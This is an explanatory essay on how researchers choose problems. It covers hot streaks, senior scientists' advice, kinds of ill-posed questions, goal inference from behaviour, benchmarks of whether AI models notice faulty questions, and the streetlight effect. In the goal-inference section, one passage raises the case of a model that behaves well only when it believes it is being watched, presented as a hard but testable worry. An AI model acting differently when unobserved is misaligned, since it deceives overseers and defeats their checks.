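Many careers include a "hot streak", a run of unusually successful work. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021), Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues asked what people do just before a hot streak starts. They studied 20,040 scientists, 2,128 artists and 4,337 film directors, and defined a scientist's hot streak by the citations each paper gathered in ten years.

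They sorted each scientist's papers into topics and scored how widely the work was spread. The score is 0 if every paper in a period is on the same topic and 1 if every paper is on a different one. For comparison, they gave each scientist's hot streak a random start date, and repeated this 1,000 times. Compared with these random dates, scientists spread their work more widely before their actual streak began and concentrated it more after it began.

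Scientists who concentrated on one topic without exploring first were less likely than chance to begin a hot streak, and so were those who explored without then concentrating. Exploring and then concentrating raised the likelihood by 19.2% over the baseline, which is a modest gain. If the baseline chance were 10%, it would rise to about 12%.

Success may also cause the concentration rather than result from it, because a scientist who gets an exciting result has good reason to stay with the topic. The first paper's fame can then bring readers to the next three. Liu and colleagues controlled for career stage and the impact of the person's work, but only an experiment could rule out these explanations.

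Compared with the other topics they had explored, the one the scientists settled on was less likely to be the latest, the most cited or the most popular. They also tended to explore in small teams and bring in more people once the streak had begun.

These results are compatible with the pivot penalty. A scientist can explore several topics within one field without moving far from the literature they know. Exploratory papers may also do badly themselves but lead to a topic on which later papers do well, which a paper-by-paper comparison would not show.

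### What senior scientists recommend

Advice from successful scientists is more specific than any of these studies, but it is based on personal experience. The four best-known advisers draw on their own careers and on the students and colleagues they happened to know.

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, used to join the chemists for lunch and ask them what the important problems in their field were. Later he asked whether they were working on any of these, and then why not. In his talk *You and Your Research*, first given in 1986, he recommended keeping a list of 10 to 20 important problems, setting aside Friday afternoons to think about large questions, and dropping everything else when a way into one of the problems appears. He thought a problem was worth attempting only if, besides having large consequences, it had an "attack", a reasonable idea of how to begin. In *Choosing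 the problem*, part of a later version of the talk, he recalls that nobody he knew at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, because nobody had an attack for them.

Peter Medawar, an immunologist who won a Nobel Prize in 1960, argued in *The Art of the Soluble* (1967) that good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve. In *Advice to a Young Scientist* (1979), he warned that almost any problem becomes interesting if one studies it closely enough. His example is a student who sets out to discover why 36% of sea urchin eggs have a small black spot. Medawar thought the only person likely to take an interest would be a colleague studying the other 64%.

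**Uri Alon**, a systems biologist, turned the choice into a graph. Alon (2009), in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, rates projects on feasibility and on interest, meaning how much they would add to knowledge. He then crosses out every project that another one beats on both. Suppose four projects score as follows, with the numbers invented:

| Project | Feasibility | Interest |
|---|---|---|
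| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 10 |

Project C can be ruled out, because B is easier and more interesting. The choice among the other three depends on the person. A new graduate student needs early success and should take A. A postdoc with limited time should take B, and someone starting a laboratory might take D and divide it into smaller projects. Alon forbids new members of his group to commit to a problem during their first three months, which they spend reading, discussing and planning. He suggests they ask what they would work on if they were the only person on earth, to separate their own interests from fashion. He also expects projects to go wrong, and tells people to switch if they find a better problem along the way.

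**Michael Fischbach**, a bioengineer at Stanford, developed a course on problem choice with the late Christopher Walsh, and set out the method in a 2024 article in *Cell*. According to Stanford News' *How to pick* (2024), he asks students to:

1. spend months on the choice, and get something on paper early;
2. use prompts to generate ideas, such as how to improve an existing process;
3. check for common traps, including problems chosen because they are easy and trends joined too late;
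4. state the goal and the main risks openly;
5. keep the method flexible, and plan several routes so that a failure on one leaves another open;
6. step back regularly from the daily work to see whether the plan still makes sense.

The planned routes are the "decision tree" in the article's title. Anthropic's *Scientific Problem Selection Skills* turns the framework into instructions for an AI assistant, so this untested advice may soon reach many more researchers.

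### How well the advice holds up

The data give some support to Alon and Fischbach's main recommendation, to look around before committing to a problem. Scientists did this before their hot streaks, and so did the art students who drew the more original pictures. But the scientists explored by writing papers on different topics over several years, and nobody has tested whether three months of reading has the same effect. Alon also advises switching when a better problem appears, which fits Dunbar's observation that the scientists he studied regularly got new hypotheses from failed predictions.

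Other advice conflicts with the data. Hamming told scientists to make a large change of field about every seven years, but Hill and colleagues' results suggest that most people do worse after such a change. Fischbach urges students to get comfortable with risk, but it's unclear whether risky work benefits the average student, who needs publications to get a job. According to the blog post *how real science labs work* (2014), Dunbar recommends that each scientist combine high- and low-risk projects, so that everyone ends up with something tangible. Given the evidence, that seems the safest approach for someone early in their career.

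All of these comparisons judge success by citations, which are a poor measure of importance because they reflect attention from other researchers, and that depends on the size of the field and on fashion. Three years may also be too short for an unusual idea to be recognised. A map of chemicals leaves out new instruments and techniques, yet Greenwald (2012), in *There Is Nothing So Theoretical as a Good Method*, found that over two decades Nobel science awards had gone much more often to contributions to method than to theory. In alignment, the gap between importance and citation count could be even larger. A report that persuaded one developer to abandon a dangerous training method might do a great deal of good but receive few citations.

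Testimony has a different fault, which is that people rarely ask unsuccessful scientists for advice. Suppose 1,000 researchers follow their inner voice, another 1,000 follow fashion, and ten from each group become famous by luck. If the first ten all credit their inner voice, students will hear ten sincere accounts of a habit that made no difference. Hamming's lunch story has this problem. He recalled that one of the chemists took the question to heart and had a distinguished career, and that he never heard of the others again. One chemist is a very small sample, and someone who takes such a question seriously might have done well anyway.

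Successful scientists may not know why they succeeded, even if they are honest. William Beveridge, an animal pathologist, thought that people with scientific taste often can't explain why a line of work attracts them, and that only the results show whether their feelings are reliable (reprinted in Brain Pickings' *On Scientific Taste*, 2012). The scientists Dunbar studied rarely remembered the analogies from a meeting when he interviewed them afterwards, and Hamming and Medawar were recalling choices from decades earlier.

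## How can one tell that a problem is ill-posed?

A researcher can choose a question carefully and still discover, after a year's work, that it can't be answered as asked. Mathematicians define this fault exactly. Outside mathematics, people also call a question ill-posed when its goal is vague, when it assumes something false, when it is the wrong question for the purpose, or when the people affected can't agree on what would solve it. These faults need different fixes, so it helps to tell them apart.

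### Three conditions from mathematics

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced the idea in the early twentieth century. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Ill-posed problems* gives the modern definition. Suppose that each set of data u leads to a solution z. The problem is well-posed if it meets three conditions:

1. Existence: every u has a solution.
2. Uniqueness: no u has more than one solution.
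3. Stability: small changes in the data produce only small changes in the solution. Formally, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that data within δ of each other have solutions within ε of each other.

A problem is ill-posed if it has no solution or more than one. The equations x + y = 2 and x + y = 3 have no common solution, and x + y = 2 alone has infinitely many.

Instability is harder to spot. Suppose a sensor measures a car's position to within a millimetre, and an engineer wants to know the car's speed. The sensor's error could be 0.001 × sin(1,000,000t) metres, which never exceeds a millimetre. Speed is the derivative of position, so the error in the calculated speed would be 1,000 × cos(1,000,000t) metres per second, which can reach 1,000 metres per second. A sensor ten times as accurate wouldn't fix this, because an error a tenth of the size could oscillate ten times as fast.

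Hadamard thought that any mathematical problem describing a physical situation had to be well-posed. Many aren't, including the problem geophysicists face when they use gravity measurements to work out what lies underground. Andrey Tikhonov, a Soviet mathematician, developed a repair called regularisation. Instead of looking for an exact fit to the data, the researcher picks the z that minimises

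(misfit between z and the data)² + α × Ω(z)

Here Ω(z) is a penalty for implausible solutions, and α controls how much the penalty counts. For the car, Ω could be large when the speed changes very quickly. The answer is now stable, but only because the engineer has added a fact that the sensor didn't measure, which is that cars don't shake thousands of times a second.

Whether a problem is well-posed also depends on which answers the researcher allows. The equation x² = 4 has two solutions, but only one if x must be positive. An ill-posed problem of this kind is badly stated, so restating it can make it well-posed.

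### Hard problems

A hard problem can be well-posed. Finding the prime factors of a 1,000-digit number may take too long to be practical, but there is exactly one correct set of factors, and anyone can check it by multiplying.

A researcher can distinguish an ill-posed problem from a hard one by imagining unlimited computing time and unlimited data of the kind the question allows. The problem is merely hard if these would settle the question, and ill-posed if two conflicting answers would still fit the data. Instability needs a separate check, since perfect data would hide it. The researcher can change the data by less than the measurement error, solve the problem again and see how much the answer changes.

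### Problems without a fixed goal

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six features of a well-structured problem:

1. There is a definite test for a solution and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
3. The solver can represent the permitted moves, and any others worth considering.
4. The solver can represent any knowledge they might gain along the way.
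5. If the problem involves acting on the world, the solver's model predicts the effects accurately.
6. All this takes a practicable amount of computation and search.

Designing a house meets almost none of these criteria. The architect starts with no definite test of a good design and no complete list of possible materials, and even a scale model won't show that the doors will stick. This fault differs from the one Hadamard described. "Find x and y such that x + y = 2" has a clear goal and clear rules but no unique answer. A house also has many acceptable designs, but that doesn't matter because the client needs only one.

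Simon denied that there is a sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. He described an architect who works on one well-structured piece at a time, such as the heating, and thinks of new requirements while working on each piece. He compared this with a description of how the British navy designed a battleship, in which about fourteen departments each had a fairly clear task but nobody had specified the whole ship in advance. Because the pieces interact, an architect who solves the heating first may later undo that solution without noticing.

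The sixth feature also makes how well structured a problem is depend on the solver. In principle, chess has a best move in every position, but no player can search far enough to be sure of finding it, so players use rough estimates of which positions are good. Simon therefore regarded choosing a single move as a well-structured problem and playing a whole game as an ill-structured one.

### False presuppositions

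A question has a false presupposition if every direct answer to it assumes something untrue. Before Lederberg and Tatum discovered sex in bacteria in 1946, biologists might have asked why bacteria had never evolved it. They could have spent years comparing explanations, all of them wrong, when the right response was to reject the premise.

The question "Which layer of this network stores the model's goal?" assumes that the model has a goal and that a single layer stores it. Both assumptions may be true, but a researcher who starts by comparing layers will probably find one that scores highest even if either is false.

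### The right answer to the wrong problem

A question can be clear, answerable and free of false premises and still be the wrong one to ask. *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (Kimball, 1957) defined this error as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". The first two kinds are the standard errors in statistics, rejecting a true hypothesis and failing to reject a false one.

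In one example, an engineer gave a statistician a list of 19 particle sizes and asked how to estimate the average size and the spread, given that his method couldn't detect particles smaller than 0.7. The statistician was busy and handed him a paper on samples with a missing tail, which correctly answered that question. But the engineer had let particles settle in a liquid and measured what percentage were larger than each of 19 fixed sizes. The list was therefore not a sample of particles, and he needed a different method.

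Kimball blamed poor communication. Researchers leave out details because they think the statistician won't understand them, and statisticians don't ask. He recommended patient and persistent questioning.

*On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind* (Mitroff and Featheringham, 1974) redefined the error of the third kind as the probability that someone has solved a different problem from the one they needed to solve. This definition is useful as a warning, but the probability is hard to calculate because doing so requires knowing which problem was the right one.

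Professional training can also push people towards the wrong problem. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* observes that an industrial engineer called into a troubled company would tend to see an inefficient flow of materials, while consultants from other specialities would see something else. *Ackoff's lift and Rory Sutherland's fantasy…* (2020) retells a story about an office building whose tenants complained of slow elevators. Engineers considered extra elevators, faster ones and computer controls, and declared the problem unsolvable. In the usual ending, a psychologist suggests putting mirrors in the lobby to occupy people while they wait, and the complaints stop. The engineers had tried to shorten the wait, but the tenants' real problem was boredom. In alignment, critics have raised a similar objection to judging interpretability tools by how accurately they reconstruct a network's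 activity.

### Wicked problems

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued that public policy problems are "wicked", while those of science and engineering are mostly "tame". They described ten properties of wicked problems but didn't say how many a problem must have to qualify. As a working definition, a problem is wicked if people can't state it without already favouring some solution, there is no agreed test of success, and each attempt to solve it has lasting consequences.

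Their main example is poverty. If poverty results from a lack of skills, the solution is education, and if it results from poor health, the solution is medical care. The diagnosis therefore determines the type of remedy. The work also has no natural end, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.

Evidence rarely settles the argument. Suppose a city hires more police to reduce street crime, and both arrests and offences then rise. Supporters can say that crime would have risen even more without the extra officers, or that the policy needs more time. The city can't rerun those years without the extra officers to find out.

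Rittel and Webber would have rejected Simon's piece-by-piece method for such problems. They argued that choosing the measure of success is the wicked part, and that mathematical methods become useful only after someone has made that choice. This seems right for policy, but they made science look tamer than it is. Their examples of tame problems include solving an equation and finding checkmate in five moves, which resemble exam questions more than research.

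Alignment has both tame and wicked problems. Measuring how often an assistant refuses a given set of 500 requests is tame, but deciding what an assistant used by a billion people should refuse is wicked, because users disagree about values and a widely used product changes what people come to expect. Rittel and Webber thought it morally objectionable to treat a wicked problem as tame, which a developer would be doing if they reported the refusal rate as an answer to what the assistant should refuse.

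A researcher can check for all of these faults before starting:

| Fault | Test | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| No solution | Describe one result that would count as an answer | Drop or relax a requirement |
| Several solutions | Try to construct a second answer that fits all the data anyone could collect | Add an assumption, or report the whole set of answers |
| Unstable solution | Change the data by less than the measurement error and solve again | Regularise, or ask for a less precise answer |
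| Ill-structured | Write down the test of success and the permitted methods | Separate out a part that has both |
| False presupposition | List what must be true for any answer to be correct, and check it | Replace the premise |
| Wrong question | Imagine having the answer, and ask whether the original worry would go away | Question the person who raised it |
| Wicked | Ask whether those affected would agree that a solution had worked, and whether a failure could be undone | Argue openly about the goal, and treat any measure as provisional |

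### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inferring a person's goals from their behaviour is one of the best-studied ill-posed problems in alignment. In reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it.

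Suppose Ana always chooses tea over coffee. If she picks whatever she likes best, her reward for tea is at least as high as her reward for coffee, but we can't infer anything more from her choice. On a scale from −1 to 1, she might rate tea at 1 and coffee at −1, tea at 0.51 and coffee at 0.50, or both at 0. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that a reward of zero everywhere is always a possible solution, because it makes every way of behaving equally good.

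Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. To choose one, they suggested favouring a reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. For Ana this gives 1 for tea and −1 for coffee. The question now has a single answer, but Ana's strong dislike of coffee comes from the selection rule, not from her behaviour.

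Occasional lapses can reveal how strong a preference is. A common model assumes that people usually choose the better option but sometimes don't:

P(tea) ÷ P(coffee) = e^(β × [R(tea) − R(coffee)])

The number β measures how reliably Ana follows her preferences. If she chooses tea nine times out of ten, the left side is 9, so β times the difference in reward is ln 9, or about 2.2. If β is 1, she prefers tea by about 2.2 units. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that seeing an agent of this general kind act in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience, determines its reward function up to a constant.

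But the same choices fit β = 2 and a preference of 1.1 units. They even fit β = −1, which would mean that Ana prefers coffee but tends to pick the drink she likes less. Her choices can't rule this out, so the researcher has to assume that β is positive.

### Why simplicity doesn't break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a general result. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. A pair fits the person if applying p to R gives the person's behaviour. At least three pairs fit an Ana who always chooses tea:

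| Ana is | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rational tea-lover | 1 | 0 | picks the highest reward |
| a perverse coffee-lover | −1 | 0 | picks the lowest reward |
| a creature of reflex | 0 | 0 | picks tea whatever the rewards |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation won't help. Any reward function fits that behaviour if the observer pairs it with a planner that ignores rewards and just produces the behaviour. An assistant trying to help could therefore make a serious mistake, because whatever it does, there is some reward function it can't rule out under which it loses at least half as much as it could in the worst possible case.

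Scientists often break ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue in four steps that this doesn't help:

1. Any pair that fits is enough to calculate the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A programmer could build each of the three pairs above from a description of the behaviour with a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as a pair can be.
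3. A realistic account of Ana has to say which of her actions express preferences and which come from forgetfulness or bias, so it needs a longer program.
4. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the rewards produces the same behaviour from opposite preferences, at almost no cost in length.

A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the silly explanations over the realistic one and couldn't distinguish the realistic one from its opposite. The argument is only partly formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that no reasonable language would do this, but they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

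An assistant has to decide which drink to bring Ana, so it can't treat explanations of her behavior as interchangeable just because they make identical predictions. A physicist can do this with theories. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of two versions of general relativity that make exactly the same predictions. No experiment will ever separate them, so a physicist can use either.

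### What an added assumption costs

If the assistant assumes that Ana usually chooses what she prefers, the question has an answer, which is that she prefers tea. But if the assumption is false, the answer may be wrong. Suppose Ana wrongly believes that the coffee machine is broken. The assistant will conclude that she dislikes coffee, and every further cup of tea will make it more confident.

Asking Ana what she prefers doesn't solve the problem, because her reply is also behaviour, and a perverse coffee-lover might misreport her preferences too. The assistant has to assume that she answers honestly. That assumption is sensible, but it can't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative". They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so humans must already share some of these assumptions.

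Assumptions are harder to check in goal inference than in geophysics. A geophysicist who adds assumptions to interpret gravity data can eventually drill and look at the rock, but any check on Ana's reward function would depend on another assumption about how she reveals her preferences.

Researchers can examine an AI system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. That could rule out a pure reflex, although they would still need to decide what in the network counts as a goal. Some worries about AI goals are well-posed but hard to test. A model that behaves well only when it believes someone is watching would act differently from a sincerely well-behaved one when both believed they were unobserved. The two explanations make different predictions, so the difficulty is staging a situation that the model finds convincing.

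### The case for working on an ill-posed question

According to the publisher's description of *Inverse and Ill-posed Problems*, Hadamard regarded ill-posed problems as physically meaningless, but the theory has since found uses in many fields of pure and applied mathematics. Mathematicians benefited because Tikhonov studied these problems despite Hadamard's view.

People sometimes also need to attempt a question before they can see what is wrong with it. Kimball's engineer went back to the statistician only because his calculation produced a number far outside the range of his printed table. The failed attempt exposed the mistake, though a more careful conversation would have been quicker. Simon's architect thinks of many requirements only after starting work on the part of the house they concern, and the molecular biologists Dunbar observed got many of their new hypotheses from failed predictions.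 Trying to infer human goals from behaviour has been useful in a similar way, since researchers now know which assumption they were making without noticing.

The work succeeded in all these cases, but nobody has counted the ill-posed questions that researchers spent whole careers on without success. A failed attempt is most useful when it shows which condition for being well-posed the question fails to meet. A researcher who has spent three months on a question and can't yet say whether it has no answer or too many should probably go back to formulating it.

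### Whether AI models notice a faulty question

Researchers now give questions to AI models, but three sets of tests from 2025 suggest that models often fail to object to bad ones. *AbstentionBench* tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included unanswerable questions, such as ones with false premises or missing information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and additional training in reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. *BrokenMath* altered competition theorems to make them false and asked for proofs. GPT-5, the best model tested, treated the false statement as true 29% of the time. *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking* found that when a maths problem lacked a necessary fact, reasoning models wrote much longer answers instead of quickly pointing out that the fact was missing.

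To build such a test, researchers need questions they know are faulty. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) creates them by taking a maths problem and deleting a random sentence that contains a number. If one sentence says that pens cost £2 each and another says that Maya buys five, deleting the first makes it impossible to work out what she pays. A language model then judges whether the problem is still solvable, and if it isn't, the method labels the deleted sentence essential. The weakness is that the labels depend on a model's ability to recognise unsolvable problems, which is the skill the training is supposed to improve.

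Labels can be unreliable even in a published dataset. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) cleaned FalseQA, a public collection of questions with and without false premises, and found "How to light and put out the fire at the same time?" labeled once as answerable and once as unanswerable.

A model can also respond well to a faulty question without refusing it. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) gives credit for asking for the missing fact, answering on a stated assumption, or declining. Its benchmark has 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises, which the researchers damaged in six ways. No model did well on all six. Several scored higher when a number was missing than when the researchers had altered a qualifying phrase, which suggests that they notice obvious gaps more easily than subtle ones.

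Noticing a fault is also different from finding its cause, and *RPCBench* (2026), a test of flawed requests for recommendations, scores the two separately. For each fault it detects, a model gets 2 points for identifying the root cause, 1 for a related but incomplete diagnosis and 0 for anything else. If a model detects 60 faults out of 100, identifies the root cause of 30 and partly diagnoses another 20, its detection rate is 60% and its diagnosis score is (30 × 2 + 20 × 1) ÷ (60 × 2), or about 67%. A researcher needs both abilities, because it is hard to rewrite a question without knowing what is wrong with it.

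Models can differ widely in how often they invent answers to questions with false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) gave 110 such questions, including some about things that don't exist, to a small model designed to run on personal devices. The model invented an answer to 69% of them, while the rates for comparable Gemma and Llama models were about 26% and 13%. It declined to answer the other 31%, but declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, so it could sometimes recognise a bad question.

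Artificial tests may make ill-posed questions look too easy to detect, since their unanswerable questions often differ from the others in topic and vocabulary. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) therefore used real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions in this collection rest on a false presupposition. The paper took 500 of these and 500 sound ones and tested whether trained detectors could tell them apart by how confident five models were in their answers. The score is the chance of ranking a random faulty question as more suspect than a random sound one, so guessing scores 0.50. The detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.58, which means a model's confidence in its answer was almost no evidence that the question was sound.

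Asking the models directly whether a question's premises were sound helped only a little. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average rating of 0.93 and faulty ones 0.84. The models tested were small, and the strongest current ones may do much better.

### Unsound research proposals

A proposal can start from a well-posed question and still describe an experiment that couldn't answer it. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can spot this before anyone runs the experiment, which is a narrower task than ranking proposals by how promising they are. They started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and kept those on which reviewers largely agreed. They then extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, leaving out the results. The final set had 1,099 proposals, 641 sound and 458 unsound according to reviewers'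 scores.

With a standard prompt, 12 models approved 92% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless its idea and design were clearly strong. Approval fell to 20% for unsound proposals and to 36% for sound ones.

The stricter wording mostly made the models reject more of everything. The gap between the approval rates for sound and unsound proposals was 18 percentage points with the standard prompt and 16 with the strict one, so on average the models had become no better at telling them apart. Consider 100 proposals in the benchmark's proportions, 58 sound and 42 unsound:

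| Prompt | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Unsound share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accept everything) | 58 | 42 | 42% |
| Standard | 53 | 31 | 37% |
| Strict | 21 | 8 | 28% |

A laboratory using the standard prompt would gain very little from the filter. With the strict prompt, it would reject 37 sound proposals and still run eight bad experiments.

The change of wording affected individual models very differently. GPT-5.4 was the most balanced model under the standard prompt, rejecting 65% of unsound proposals and approving 75% of sound ones, but under the strict prompt it rejected every proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 improved under the strict prompt, where it rejected 72% of unsound proposals, up from 28%, and still approved 66% of sound ones. A prompt that works for one model may therefore be useless for another, so anyone using a model as a filter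 should first test it on proposals of known quality.

The reviewers had seen the full papers, so they might have marked some proposals down for disappointing results that the models couldn't see. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same information the models received. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. But only one researcher judged each proposal, and the study doesn't show how well humans would score on the full task. The benchmark also leaves out proposals with middling scores, which would probably be harder to judge.

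The models did detect blatant faults. When Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and inserted experiments that plainly didn't match the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%. A researcher can reasonably use a model this capable to catch a gross mismatch between question and experiment, but its approval is weak evidence that a proposal has no subtler flaws.

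## Why do researchers drift toward easy problems that matter less?

Researchers can often tell within months whether a project is working, but they may wait decades to learn whether it mattered. Existing data and tools also favour problems that earlier work has made easier, as do grants and jobs. These pressures can pull a whole field toward easier questions, even if everyone in it would rather work on important ones.

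This is usually called the streetlight effect, after a joke, retold in The New Republic, about a drunk who looks for his wallet under a streetlight instead of where he thinks he dropped it because the light is better there. Khurana (2023), in *Streetlight Effects*, treats the effect as a psychological bias in what scientists choose to study, and critics have accused alignment research of it too. But researchers can also drift toward easy problems when everyone is behaving sensibly.

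### Existing data and tools

Human genes are the best-documented case. About 5% of the more than 19,000 that code for proteins account for half of the publications. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) tried to predict the number of papers on each gene from 430 chemical, physical and biological features. For the 12,948 genes with complete data, the predictions had a rank correlation of .64 with the actual numbers. Just 15 features did almost as well, including the length of the gene and the amount of its product that cells make. Scientists had long suspected these features affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods. Adding the number of papers on related genes in mice, flies and other laboratory organisms raised the correlation to .87.

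Researchers also kept focusing on the genes that were studied early. The 16% of genes that had appeared in the literature by 1991 accounted for 49% of it in 2015. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* (Phan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) found that recorded knowledge of human proteins remained very unequal from 2013 to 2022.

Popular genes are popular partly because they matter more. The most-studied genes were about three to five times as likely to show genetic signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait or disease. Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* that heavily studied genes have changed less during evolution, which suggests that mutations in them tend to do harm. Neglected genes are more often young, weakly active and confined to a few tissues, so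 they are probably also harder to study.

Funding, however, followed convenience more closely than links to disease. Using gene features and the history of research on related genes, Stoeger and colleagues predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had spent on each gene, with a correlation of .70. Known links to disease alone gave a correlation of only .43, and adding them to the first model raised its correlation only to .73. The comparison doesn't fully separate convenience from importance, since a gene that cells use heavily may be both easier to detect and more important.

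Scientists also abandon unfamiliar genes after finding evidence for them. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, examined experiments that measure thousands of genes at once. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes showed a difference in at least one experiment, but the titles and abstracts named only 161 of them, mostly ones already well studied. Of the yes-or-no factors the researchers tested, the best predictor of a mention was whether a public catalogue offered a plasmid, a ready-made piece of DNA for working with the gene. But laboratories may produce plasmids for genes they already study, so the availability of a plasmid could be a result of attention as well as a cause.

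Researchers at first stuck to familiar topics even in an emergency. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that early COVID-19 research studied genes flagged by genome-wide data only if scientists had already studied them more than other genes before the pandemic. It was too early to say how many of the ignored genes mattered.

### A decent lead can stop the search

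*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple model to show that accurate data can steer sensible people away from the best project. Suppose five people choose among five projects in each of two rounds. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of 6 and a 20% chance of 15. Everyone collects the full value of the project they choose, even if others choose it too. After the first round, they all learn what the chosen projects were worth.

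With no data, the five people spread out and try every project. They earn 3.6 each on average in the first round (0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 15). The chance that at least one project is worth 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. In the second round everyone switches to the best project found, which is worth 11.0 on average, for a total of 14.6 each.

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. Anyone who tries an unknown project gives up an average of 2.4 in the first round (6 − 3.6). They have a 20% chance of finding a project worth 15, which would add 9 in the second round, for an average gain of 1.8. That is less than the 2.4 they give up, so all five choose the known project twice and end up with 12 each. But if one person had explored, all five could have used any discovery. The group would have gained 9 on average, and the explorer would have received only a fifth of that while bearing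 the whole loss of 2.4.

In December 2024, 180 people played a version of this game online, searching five mountains for gems. When players could see a medium-value gem from the start, the share of hidden mountains they explored was 39 percentage points lower, and they earned about 5% less. In rounds that contained a top-value gem, they were 56% less likely to find one. Seeing a low-value gem made no significant difference.

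Competition weakened the effect. The drop in exploration was about half as large when at most three players could profit from the same mountain, and it disappeared when only one could. Scientists who avoid a problem because a rival is working on it may therefore be helping their field.

Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 5,519 diseases. Two cases illustrate it. In 1982 a study found a moderate link between the gene APOA1 and Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of HDL cholesterol. Researchers pursued that lead and didn't identify the real cause, the gene ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited colon disease, produced only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the gene responsible in 1991, eight years earlier than for Tangier disease, even though the two diseases had received a similar number of publications.

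Across the whole sample, the researchers compared diseases whose best candidate gene by 2000 had medium support with diseases whose best candidate had weak support. Those with medium support were less likely to have a breakthrough later. The paper's abstract reports a difference of 16 percentage points, while its main regression gives 11 points and a delay of 1.7 years. The difference was 17 points in the quarter of diseases with the fewest scientists and not statistically significant in the quarter with the most. This pattern is consistent with the game.

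Promising early leads might simply be more common in diseases where breakthroughs are hard to make. To account for this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that scientists tend to study a human gene earlier if mice have a version of it, because experiments are cheaper. Diseases where more of these genes happened to be of medium value had fewer and later breakthroughs.

This doesn't fully remove the problem, because a disease with many medium-value genes may have many small causes and no single strong one to find. When the researchers kept only diseases for which someone eventually found a strong gene, the delay remained, but total exploration no longer differed. Their score for a gene also rises with the number of sources supporting it, so the score partly measures how much attention the gene has received. The experiment is better evidence for the mechanism, and the genetic data suggest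 that it also operates outside the laboratory.

### Lighting the whole street

Researchers whose search narrows when they have data on only a few projects might search more widely if they had data on all of them. AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind AI system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, made it possible to test this. Determining one structure by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures.

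*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared proteins that already had an experimental structure with proteins that didn't. Basic research on proteins without a structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to those with one. Early drug research showed no such shift, though the data were noisy and covered only about three years.

*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) estimated that full coverage by confident AlphaFold2 predictions raised the number of new experimental structures for a protein by 41%. The increase came from further work on proteins that already had a structure. The number of first structures didn't increase, and proteins solved for the first time tended to be closely related to ones already solved. However, *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found that a long decline in the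 study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2.

The studies count different things. Hill and Stein count papers about a protein, which are cheaper to produce than structures. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well with those it predicts badly, while Sun and colleagues follow the whole field over time. A field could become more adventurous overall even if good predictions mainly encouraged follow-up work. The results give some support to funding data that cover a whole field, but scientists may still spend their most expensive experiments on familiar ground. (*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, for its part, argues that AI tools in general narrow the questions scientists ask.)

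### Quick feedback

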